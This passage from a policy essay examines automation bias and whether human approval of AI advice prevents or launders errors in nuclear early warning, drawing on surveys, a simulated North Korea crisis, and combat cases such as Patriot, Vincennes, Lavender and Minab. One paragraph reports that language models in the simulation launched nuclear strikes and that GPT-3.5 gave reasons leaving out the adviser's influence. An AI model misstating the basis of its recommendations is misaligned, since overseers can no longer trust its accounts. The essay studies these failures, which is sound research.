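The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they thought 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent to everything would score 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 percent of the officials did worse than 0.250.

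The officials' rank and experience didn't seem to help much, since 775 people recruited online were about as overconfident on the same questions as one group of officials. This makes it harder to dismiss experiments on the public by assuming that senior people would do better.

Overconfidence of this kind would lead people to reject some wrong machine advice, but also some right advice. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that a missile unit is still at its base. Software then reports that the unit has left, and such a report is five times as likely if the unit has left as if it has not. The analyst's odds that the unit is still there fall from 9 to 1 to 1.8 to 1, or about 64 percent, so she would reject the report even after taking it into account. But if her 90 percent judgments are right only 57 percent of the time, like the officials', the chance that the unit is still there should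 be about 21 percent.

The officials also leaned towards false positives, meaning they found it easier to believe a claim than to doubt it. Friedman tested this by asking different people opposite versions of the same question. For example, half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average estimates should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such questions, the sum averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent for 244 of them.

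None of this research involved AI, but the finding is relevant to the laundering view's claim about framing. An alert in effect prompts the officer to judge how likely it is that a track is a missile. If officials tend to favour whichever claim they are asked about, that prompt alone could raise her estimate before she has weighed the software's evidence. A display that prompted her to judge how likely the track was to be a satellite or debris might lower her estimate for a missile. This is an inference from surveys about world affairs, and the effect might be smaller for people who assess tracks every day.

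Friedman measured quick intuitions, and officials put less effort into a survey than into their work. A warning centre also has procedures that might correct a hasty judgment. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were, if anything, underconfident. But he also notes that group discussion sometimes makes individual biases worse, so it is unclear whether groups and procedures generally reduce overconfidence.

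### Whether training explains the difference

The researchers favor training as the explanation for the West Point cadets' lower error rate, and Defense One's headline says that cadets can learn to evaluate AI better. The academy teaches cadets to aim for "justified confidence", which means expecting of a system only what its real accuracy supports. It had also made humans and machines a special academic theme in 2024–25. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI. They were less likely than the public to think that AI is more accurate than people, but more likely to see benefits in it.

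The study cannot show that training caused any of this, because the researchers did not assign some cadets to receive it and others not to. West Point selects its students, and 59 percent of the cadets had a scientific or technical education, compared with 36 percent of the public sample. The public also answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, while the cadets answered in 2025, when people had had many chances to see AI tools confidently give wrong answers. The researchers argue that the average person's understanding of AI had not changed enough to matter, though they attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity to the spread of AI tools in between.

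The researchers' own statistics also give reason to doubt that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. In the adjusted analysis, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI made a significant difference to how often people followed wrong advice, but being a West Point cadet did. The analysis looked only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn found. Still, something else about the cadets may have protected them, such as selection, discipline or confidence in their own eyesight.

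Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets were also young and at the start of their careers, and a mid-career officer with years of experience on one system might trust it more or less than they did. The researchers also mention the risk that a military's standing procedures could instruct people to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. Individual training would not remove this risk, because an officer who followed the procedures would pass on wrong advice even if she had no bias of her own.

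Better evidence that training can work comes from Friedman, who did assign people at random. Before the survey, some officials spent about two minutes reading a short account, with a graph, of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not read it. The trained officials still did worse than the 0.250 that anybody could get by answering 50 percent throughout, but the training closed about 40 percent of the untrained group's gap to that score.

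Officials claiming less certainty accounted for 91 percent of the improvement. They did not become much better at telling true statements from false ones. Friedman surveyed each official only once, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a week or through years of uneventful shifts. He notes that the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study, identified training methods that durably improved predictions about world politics.

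Training of this kind could even increase reliance on machines. In the aircraft game, people who knew they had done badly in practice were more likely to accept the AI's advice. Officers who learn to doubt their own judgment could likewise rely more on a machine's score. Friedman recommends that officials discount the certainty of the advice they receive as well as their own, which might prevent this if they applied it to software. A proper test would randomly assign officers to training, perhaps including practice with planted machine failures, and then show them both right and wrong alerts before they had formed a view.

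## Nuclear stakes, time pressure and combat experience

The firebreak and laundering views differ on whether nuclear stakes make people more careful or a short deadline makes them more dependent on the machine. The cadet experiments can't settle this, because identifying an aircraft in a survey isn't frightening. A simulated nuclear crisis and the records of real combat are closer to a missile warning, but still not very close.

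### A simulated crisis with North Korea

Tao Burga ran the simulation as an undergraduate. His honours thesis at Brown University compared how people and language models behave when AI is part of nuclear command and control, according to *Tao Burga*, his staff profile at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

Each of the study's 113 human participants faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each described by 25 early-warning indicators. A calm indicator might read "no abnormalities", while an alarming one might describe a sudden near-silence in communications, which could mean that North Korea had switched to secure channels before an attack. Participants had 1 minute and 45 seconds to read the indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. That allowed about four seconds per indicator, even if they spent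 no time on the estimate or the decision.

Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but Burga controlled its content. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In one group, the AI's assessments roughly matched the outcome every time. In the other, the AI made one error, rating a plainly low-risk crisis as very dangerous.

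The fifth crisis was the test, and it put people in roughly Petrov's position. The indicators looked benign, but the AI gave a 67 percent chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

| Group | Launched a nuclear strike | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 3 of 34 | 8.8% |
| AI that had been right in all four earlier crises | 11 of 35 | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed in one earlier crisis | 4 of 44 | 9.1% |

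Burga reported the percentages, and these are the only head counts that fit both them and a total of 113.

For the AI with a clean record, transmission was 31.4 − 8.8 = 22.6 percentage points. Its wrong advice more than tripled the share of people who started a nuclear war, which fits the laundering view better than the firebreak view. A supporter of the firebreak view could still call the result a success, because about 69 percent of the group that received this advice refused to launch. The groups were small, so the estimate is rough, with a 95 percent range of about 5 to 41 points.

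Most participants did not simply adopt the AI's estimate of the chance of a North Korean launch. Burga estimated that people became more likely to launch than not once they put that chance at about 61 percent, so most of the clean-record group would have launched if everyone in it had accepted the AI's 67 percent. Instead, the AI raised the group's own estimates well above what the indicators suggested, which was enough to lead some of them to launch.

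Some of this deference may have been reasonable, since a participant who had not finished reading the 25 indicators might sensibly have thought that the software had assessed them better. But four correct assessments are a short track record, and the AI used only indicators that participants could read for themselves, so it offered no independent evidence. It is therefore arguable whether this was automation bias in the strict sense. Either way, participants passed on the AI's influence, and having good reasons to trust it would not have protected people in North Korea.

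The most hopeful result is that seeing the AI fail once beforehand almost removed the effect. Burga suggested that simulated failures during training might protect real operators. This deserves a larger test, since his result is also compatible with the AI having added as much as 13 points in that group. The planted failure was of the same kind as the one in the test and came only minutes before it. The final test also included only wrong advice, so people who had seen the AI fail might have ignored a correct warning just as readily.

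The simulation has other limits, most of which Burga acknowledged. About 68 percent of the participants reported no relevant expertise, 7 percent had a background in nuclear security and 9 percent had some connection to the military. Their average age was 27. No group received its advice from a human, so it is unclear whether the 67 percent figure would have persuaded as many people if it had come from an analyst. Each participant faced only one test crisis. Burga posted his results before peer review. Without any AI, 3 of 34 people launched on indicators that looked harmless, which also suggests that some participants did not treat the choice as a president would.

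Burga ran the same crises on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. When the AI adviser had a clean record, GPT-3.5 launched in 9 of 10 runs and GPT-4 in 4 of 10. Neither launched without the adviser. These models are several generations old, so the rates are of historical interest only. AI Frontiers counts scores of similar projects on AI and nuclear war. GPT-3.5's stated reasons may matter for longer, because in five of its nine launches they left out the adviser's warning and described the indicators themselves as alarming. Anyone using one model to check another would want to know whether newer models still do this.

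### Higher stakes and less time

Burga gave every participant the same deadline and the same imaginary stakes, so his simulation can't show what happens when either changes.

Some evidence suggests that people rely on machines less when they care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments that found automation bias with experiments that did not. Five of the experiments that found it used paid crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four experiments that found none used experts on tasks that matched their work, and three others with experts on realistic tasks found only weak signs of it. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier research came from people with no incentive to check the machine's advice.

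That would be good news for warning centres, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stakes. The experts cared more than the crowd workers, but they also knew more. Most of the experiments that found automation bias also asked for predictions, which are harder than judgments about something already in front of the person. Deciding whether North Korea is about to launch requires a prediction too. When Enke and Zimmermann changed only the stakes, by tripling payments, people worked longer but made almost the same error.

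Experience in a high-stakes job doesn't always help either. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases, using an AI early-warning tool in several configurations. The AI made them slightly better in some situations and much worse in others. The researchers write that human experts often struggle to recognise and recover from an AI's mistakes. The cases were historical, though, so no patients were in danger during the tests.

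Time pressure probably works in the opposite direction to stakes. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) explains why, using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic judgment and slower, deliberate reasoning. Deadlines favour fast judgment, which tends to treat the information in view as all there is. For example, an alert may be on an officer's screen while the notice about last month's announced exercise is in somebody's files. If she is terrified of being wrong, she will want to look for that notice, but her fear can't improve the decision if she has only ten seconds to make it.

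Amoroso and colleagues also distinguish between two reasons for having too little time. Time is inherently short when a missile is in flight, but superiors can also make it short by demanding that people keep up with the machine. Both have happened in recent wars.

These combat examples are also biased, because investigators write reports about engagements that went wrong, not about those in which a crew saw a bad classification and held fire. The combat record therefore consists mostly of errors that people let through, while the Cold War record contains only alarms that they stopped. Neither record is enough to estimate how often human judgment works, but the combat cases are useful for showing how it fails.

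### Patriot crews in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires at those that pose a threat. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes its settings. In the most manual setting, an operator labels each track as friend, unknown or hostile, using its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer. In the semi-automatic setting, the software identifies and ranks threats, and an operator orders each shot. In the automatic setting, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

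During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the crews believed these classifications. A British inquiry found that the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. In at least one of the war's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the shot.

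The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and blamed a series of failures, "some human and some machine". It found that the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. The Army's 2002 guidance had made the faster, automatic setting the default because a ballistic missile leaves operators very little time. Critics said that the training consisted of rote drills and gave operators little practice in judgment. Patriot had done well in the 1991 Gulf War, and Kahn and colleagues think that crews learned to react quickly and trust the system from this record, the guidance and the training.

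This is the best combat evidence for the laundering view. The machine was wrong, but a trained person with the power to refuse approved its output, which satisfied the rule that a human must decide. A researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues concluded that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is in practice fully automatic.

Transmission can't be measured from this episode, because nobody knows how often the same crews would have fired on friendly aircraft if they had classified the tracks themselves. The episode is also weaker evidence about individual psychology than the phrase "automation bias" suggests, because the crews were doing roughly what the Army had taught them. Their training suited an enemy who fired many ballistic missiles, but it worked badly in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a battery tracks 1,000 friendly aircraft for every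 enemy missile, and that the software mistakes one aircraft in 500 for a missile. It would classify 99.8 percent of the friendly aircraft correctly, but two out of three of its missile alerts would be wrong. A crew that knew only the first figure would trust the software far too much. At the same error rate, an even larger share of nuclear alerts would be false, because a nuclear attack is much rarer than a missile in a conventional war.

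### The USS Vincennes in 1988

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job for ships, but the Navy uses it differently. Several qualified sailors normally help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic setting. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a preference for human decisions.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The crew believed an Iranian fighter was about to attack and reported a descending military aircraft, although the ship's Aegis combat system showed a climbing civilian one. By the official American account, the captain had a little under four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. Later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly.

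The crew of the Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was already fighting Iranian boats, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. In 1960 and 1983, knowledge of the political situation helped officers see that a warning made no sense, but what the Vincennes crew knew of their situation made a false belief look sensible. This fits the selective trust that Pogrebna and Paul observed in their workshop.

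Kahn and colleagues treat the case as one of bias against automation, but the crew don't seem to have weighed what the display showed and rejected it. Under stress, they appear not to have taken it in, and they reported what they feared.

The Vincennes shootdown is harder to reconcile with the firebreak view than with the laundering view, because people made the error and the machine's correct data did not stop it. But it also shows that disregarding a machine can be as deadly as deferring to it, which critics of AI advice sometimes forget. People who distrust their equipment don't necessarily hold their fire, either. A Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, warned that the system for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction. It told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. If time was short and no correct reply came, crews had to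 assume that the contact was an enemy.

### Review times in Gaza

The Patriot and Vincennes crews had little time because they believed something was flying towards them. If press reports are right, the people who reviewed AI-generated targets in Gaza were rushed mainly because their superiors wanted more targets.

Most of what outsiders know about the Israeli military's automated targeting comes from articles that the magazines +972 and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024, which Amoroso and colleagues summarise. The articles are based on anonymous sources in the military's targeting division. After the division automated the generation of targets, its output rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, or about 700 times as many. One source compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another said that the people reviewing targets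 marked by a system called Lavender often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each person, just to make sure that the target was male. The system reportedly made errors in about 10 percent of cases, and some of the people it marked had a loose connection to militant groups or none.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said in 2024 that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The two sides disagree about what Lavender was, but their accounts of the review may conflict less than they seem to, since a directive can require an independent examination and a busy reviewer can still spend only 20 seconds on it. The 20-second figure comes from one source's description of his own practice, and no independent measurement of review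 times appears to be public.

If that description is accurate, reviewers passed on nearly all of the software's errors. A reviewer who checks only that the target is a man will approve every man the software has marked by mistake, and nobody would have proposed most of those men without the software.

Incentives could have produced this result even if the reviewers did not particularly trust the AI. Amoroso and colleagues point out that a reviewer who overrides a recommendation takes the blame if he is wrong, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. Approving is therefore safer for the reviewer's career. This may explain why the Israeli personnel in the targeting experiment described earlier, who had no quota, were less willing to approve a strike when an AI recommended it, while reviewers in the field reportedly approved almost everything.

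### Targets in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has produced far more documented AI-supported targeting. The Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence. *AI at War* (Newsmax, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed how the system turns an observed threat into a series of steps towards a strike and offers the commander options. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

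Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has made the boldest claim about targeting speed. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) replayed an interview in which he said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks for the Iran war. Someone working 12 hours a day without a break would have had about five minutes for each target. His figures imply that this person planned targets more than 1,000 times as fast as each planner did for the 2003 war. Palantir sells the software, so the figures are better evidence of how it markets its product than of how long anyone spent on a target.

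The best-documented failure happened on the first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation report, but officials involved in the investigation described the findings anonymously to Bloomberg, and Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) carries that account. The officials blamed an accumulation of smaller mistakes, including gaps in the information about the site, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, less time to finalise targets and overreliance on AI.

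The account shows unusually clearly how a human error can pass through software and appear to have been checked. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which draws on the same Bloomberg investigation, reports that satellite images showed new walls and entrances by about 2017 and a football field a year later. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system, and the main targeting database continued to list the site as military. Targeting officials reportedly used an image about seven years old that did not show the school, which is hard to reconcile with the other dates.

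Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Work on target lists that had taken staff hours in earlier wars took minutes with the software, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven to look for factors that would disqualify a target. If Maven could not reliably do this before, the staff had taken the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence had been checked, when nobody had checked it. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams had reviewed the site either.

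Albergotti (2026) gave a rival account in March in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reporting that the compound had probably been on a target list that analysts built up over decades. Central Command maintains the list, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Human reviewers would normally check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti's sources thought AI might have prevented the error by comparing old and new images or by searching the internet, where Iranian business listings mentioned the school.

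These accounts agree more than their headlines suggest. People made the original error and left it in the database, and others then relied on software that did not check for such errors. The later account carries more weight because it comes from officials who worked on the investigation, but they spoke anonymously about a report that outsiders cannot read. Its repetition in other newspapers does not make it more reliable, since they all share one source. It is not known how long anyone spent on the Minab target or what they saw.

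The error at Minab was one of omission rather than of people obeying bad advice from a machine. A warning centre could make the same kind of mistake if its officers assumed the software would flag a faulty sensor while the contractor assumed the officers were checking the sensors.

Speed was partly a choice here, too. Newsmax cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the United States was striking 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Reviewing each of 400 daily targets for an hour would take 50 people working eight-hour shifts, a small number for the US military. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the Pentagon uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. Other former officials told him that the software largely did what its programmers intended and that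 the humans may have been unable to keep up.

Faster targeting does not seem to have protected civilians in early American experiments with military AI in Somalia. Shabibi (2026) examined these experiments in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. He found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm, and reported that civilian harm rose after its introduction. The rise could have many causes, so it is stronger evidence against the promise of safer strikes than it is that the software killed people.

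### What carries over to a nuclear decision

Messmer cites the Patriot shootdowns and the reports about Lavender as warnings about AI in nuclear early warning. The comparison holds for only some features of these cases, and direct evidence won't settle which ones. Shanahan thinks no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient.

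Repetition is the part of combat experience that applies least to nuclear decisions. A reviewer in Gaza reportedly approved one target after another, and the work became routine. Serious nuclear alarms are rare, so an officer is unlikely to treat one as routine. She would also know within half an hour that a warning was false, because no warheads would arrive, while staff who approve a strike on the wrong house may never find out. But repetition does affect the lower levels of the chain, where sensor crews process every foreign rocket launch and intelligence analysts read AI summaries daily. After four good results, Burga's participants trusted the AI enough to follow a first-strike recommendation, and an analyst might see thousands of good results.

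Rank affects combat and nuclear decisions differently, which could help or hurt. The reviewers in Gaza answered to superiors who wanted approvals, and the Patriot crews followed Army guidance. Nobody can put a president under that kind of pressure, but the officers who rate the confidence of a warning are subject to it. A president has the most freedom of anyone in the American chain of command to reject the AI's advice, but has had much less practice than any Patriot crew and probably knows the least about how the AI can fail.

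The time pressure of a nuclear warning is usually closer to what Patriot crews faced than to that of targeting in Gaza. The president's eight minutes are more than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had and about twice what the captain of the Vincennes had, but the decision is far larger. Some of the time pressure is still a matter of policy, since a state whose forces can survive an attack may choose to wait.

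Some people hope that AI will ease the deadline by detecting launches sooner. Amoroso and colleagues doubt it, because staff must spend the extra minutes making sure that the AI is right. But officers have to check a warning from any source, so if software reports a launch two minutes earlier, the president gains two minutes unless the report takes longer to check than an ordinary one. Checking opaque software's reports could well take longer, but that depends on how its designers build it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists time for human review among the features of lower-risk uses of AI. Maintenance and peacetime planning usually allow that time, unlike missile warning.

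The best reason to expect better results in nuclear decisions than in combat is that leaders are reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Patriot crews are there to shoot and targeting staff to find targets, whereas almost every leader would do a great deal to avoid a nuclear strike. Burga notes research suggesting that senior decision-makers may be less willing than the public to use nuclear weapons. Reluctance would make the AI's influence smaller in absolute terms, but not necessarily harmless. In Burga's simulation, the AI with a clean record multiplied the odds of a strike by about 4.7. If it had the same effect on a leader who would otherwise strike in 1 in 1,000 such crises, that leader would strike in about 1 in 200. Nobody knows whether the factor would be the same for a real leader, and it might be much lower.

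Reluctance also applies mainly to the last step, the launch itself. Reporting medium confidence or ordering bombers to get ready feels cautious to the people who do it, and people may follow wrong advice more easily when it calls only for caution. Burga describes a scenario in which a false assessment leads one state to put its nuclear forces on alert, the other side sees preparations for an attack and responds in kind, and its response then looks like proof that the assessment was right. American forces took precautions of this kind during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

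## Whether human approval lends machine advice legitimacy

The simulated crisis and the combat records mostly concern how far machine advice changes what people decide. On the laundering view, a person's approval also gives the advice authority it has not earned. Suppose a duty officer's software scores a harmless track as a probable missile. She reports medium confidence in an attack, and bomber crews start their engines before the radars show that nothing is coming. Her approval may have made a commander take the score seriously that night, and it may determine who takes the blame at the inquiry. Officials may also have bought the software years earlier because they were promised that a person would approve its scores. Academics have described effects like these, though not in nuclear command.

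### Blame after a failure

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named the effect seen at the inquiry after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though she had little control over it, and this blame protects the technology.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also put up with a troublesome filter for weeks. Within two weeks of the accident, a newspaper blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.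 A presidential commission described problems throughout the system but also wrote that the accident would have been minor except for human failures.

The duty officer would be exposed in the same way. She could have rejected the score, and the software's makers could truthfully say they had left the decision to her. Few people outside the warning centre would ask whether her screen had shown her anything besides the score.

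Elish does not expect people to be blamed after every failure. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after nearly two years, when the manufacturer was already known to be at fault. People are more likely to be blamed when a failure is sudden and public and they seemed able to prevent it. The nuclear false alarms roughly fit this pattern. In June 1980 the officers caught the error, and engineers blamed a chip. Popular accounts of the November 1979 alarm blame somebody who loaded a training tape.

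Blaming officers for the software's failures could give its advice more legitimacy. Suppose the software raises ten false alerts in a year, and officers dismiss eight and pass on two. If the centre records the two as officers' mistakes and ignores the eight because nothing happened, the software will appear to have made no errors, and the next commander would trust it more than he should. This is an inference from Elish's argument, but Burga's participants relied much less on the AI after seeing it fail, so hiding its failures could keep reliance much higher.

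### Hiding behind the machine, or hiding the machine

In a 2019 philosophy article, *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe agency laundering, in which a person uses a process or technology to avoid answering for her own decision. In their example, a university department chair wants to abolish a subject. She could do so herself, but she appoints a committee that she knows will abolish it, then tells the angry specialists that the committee decided. On this account, the deepest wrong is that nobody can ask for her real reasons, and this is wrong even if abolishing the subject was sensible. A chair who foresaw the same result but delegated out of a real commitment to democratic government would not be laundering, because she would only have to explain the delegation.

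The next table applies the five conditions of their definition to the duty officer and to a leader who has already decided to strike and asks for a forecast he knows will be alarming.

| Condition | Leader who wants to strike | Duty officer who repeats a score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is responsible for the matter | Yes, he decides on the use of force | Yes, she rates the warning |
| Gives something else a part in causing the result | He has the forecast made and acts on it | She lets the score shape her rating |
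| Credits it with qualities such as neutrality | He calls the forecast objective | She treats the score as reliable |
| Obscures her or his own part by doing so | Yes, he hides that he had already decided | No, she hides the software's part |
| Fails to give a proper account as a result | He explains the forecast instead of his reasons | Her account may leave out the software |

The leader fits the definition because he takes too little responsibility for the assessment. The officer takes too much, so she does not fit it, even though the view that people pass on machine framing also borrows the word "laundering". Rubel and colleagues touch on a case like hers when they discuss Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after reading a report that included a computer's risk score. The judge said that Loomis's conduct and history had led him to a similar conclusion. Rubel and colleagues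 note that if he had unknowingly made up these reasons to fit the score, his explanation would be hiding the software's influence, not his own.

### Rules that rely on a human check

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people can't do what the policies expect of them. He concluded that the policies legitimise flawed software. They give officials a false sense of security about adopting it, and they let agencies and vendors shift the blame for its errors onto front-line staff. In one of his cases, Detroit police made a wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition match, and the police chief blamed poor detective work.

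Applied to nuclear warning, his argument is that the officer's approval can affect decisions before any alert sounds. A defence ministry that would never let software rate an attack by itself might buy it if she is to confirm its ratings. If she can't tell good ratings from bad ones, the ministry has accepted a risk that it believes it has avoided.

Rubel and colleagues view the Loomis ruling more favorably than Green does. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores only if independent factors also supported the sentence. It barred them from using the scores to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and it required written warnings about the scores' limits. Rubel and colleagues think this prevented laundering by placing responsibility on the judge. Green thinks the court let a contested tool into sentencing by relying on a check that may not work.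 The two views concern different questions, since a rule can make clear who is responsible for a decision without making that person better at spotting a bad score.

Green's conclusion depends on how badly people oversee machines, and the West Point cadets did better than his argument would suggest, rejecting most of the wrong advice they received. Green also assumes that oversight rules lead officials to adopt software they would otherwise have refused, which is hard to establish from policy documents. American commanders have expressed enthusiasm for AI while promising to keep a human in the loop, but we don't know whether they would want less AI if they could not make that promise.

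### The next official, the public and the law

The first person whose trust matters is the commander, who may count the officer's report as a second piece of evidence, as participants in the double-counting experiments did with overlapping estimates. But those participants were judging numbers, not a colleague's endorsement of a machine. Studies that vary the source of the advice are more relevant, and their results conflict. The Israeli personnel preferred information from human officers, which suggests that an AI's recommendation would be approved more often under an officer's name, but for the West Point cadets a human name would have added little.

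*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants judged how another player in a cooperation game would behave before deciding whether to cooperate. Among those who thought the other player very likely to let them down, 6 percent cooperated without advice and 44 percent cooperated when an AI encouraged it. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. If commanders were like these players, an officer who presented the software's advice under her own name would make it less persuasive rather than more.

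None of these experiments compared a machine alert alone with one that a human had endorsed. No published study appears to have done this with nuclear or security officials, so the claim that human approval makes the next official trust an alert too much is plausible but untested.

Public opinion matters because governments defend military AI to their voters and allies by pointing to the human in charge. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, had people rate the legitimacy of government decisions in short scenarios. Human oversight raised the ratings of algorithmic decisions even when these were likely to produce significant errors, and it raised them most for important decisions, such as those about parole, policing and health care. This is the best evidence so far that human oversight lends legitimacy to algorithmic decisions. Some of the extra legitimacy may be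 deserved, since a person who can hear an appeal is useful even if the software makes mistakes. But people also seem to give credit for oversight without knowing whether it works, and since the effect was largest for important decisions, it might be large for nuclear ones too.

Elish's account of blame has some experimental support. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less than the human. The Therac-25 and the failed chip of 1980 are examples of the first case, and Three Mile Island is an example of the second. A duty officer who endorses a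 wrong alert also fits the second case, so the public would probably blame the software too little. However, the participants were judging road accidents, and nobody seems to have asked the same question about a false nuclear alarm.

Approval can also change how the law treats a decision. The European Union's data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain serious decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an agency can avoid the rule by adding a human, although under regulators' guidance a token check does not count. The law does not cover national security, but it shows why an organisation might want a person's signature more than their scrutiny. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, and Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld this, although autopilots now do most of the flying.

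In the United States, the officer's approval adds nothing to the legal force of a launch order, because the President needs nobody's agreement, but it might matter in international law. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can justify using force because it honestly but mistakenly believed that an attack on it had begun. Amoroso and colleagues say that the debate has mostly concerned cyberattacks but is more troubling for AI in nuclear warning. In 1996 the International Court of Justice left open the possibility of lawful nuclear use only in extreme self-defence, when the state's survival is at stake, and a false warning of a large attack would seem to show such a situation. If a mistake must be reasonable to count as an excuse, a government would have a motive to cite the officers who confirmed the warning, though this is an inference, since no court has had to decide such a case.

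### A leader who has already decided

A person can also gain authority from machine advice, as happened in the European workshop, and a leader might seek it out for that purpose. Rubel and colleagues give the example of Uber, the ride-hailing company, whose software told drivers to expect higher fares at busy times. Some drivers arrived to find the higher fares gone, partly because the message had brought out so many of them. Uber's chief executive at the time said the market set the price, although Uber had built the system. A leader could similarly put his forces on alert because of a forecast, set off the kind of spiral Burga describes, and then say the software had predicted the attack. Rubel and colleagues add that blaming the outcome on a machine too opaque for anyone to predict would itself be laundering.

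Professionals sometimes use tools to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment software particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk. No comparable survey of nuclear or security officials seems to exist.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports the best-known experiments on whether officials follow advice that suits them. It uses the term "selective adherence" for following algorithmic advice when it matches a stereotype. In three survey experiments in the Netherlands, participants made decisions about teachers in an imaginary school. They saw a prediction of the teachers' performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with conflicting information.

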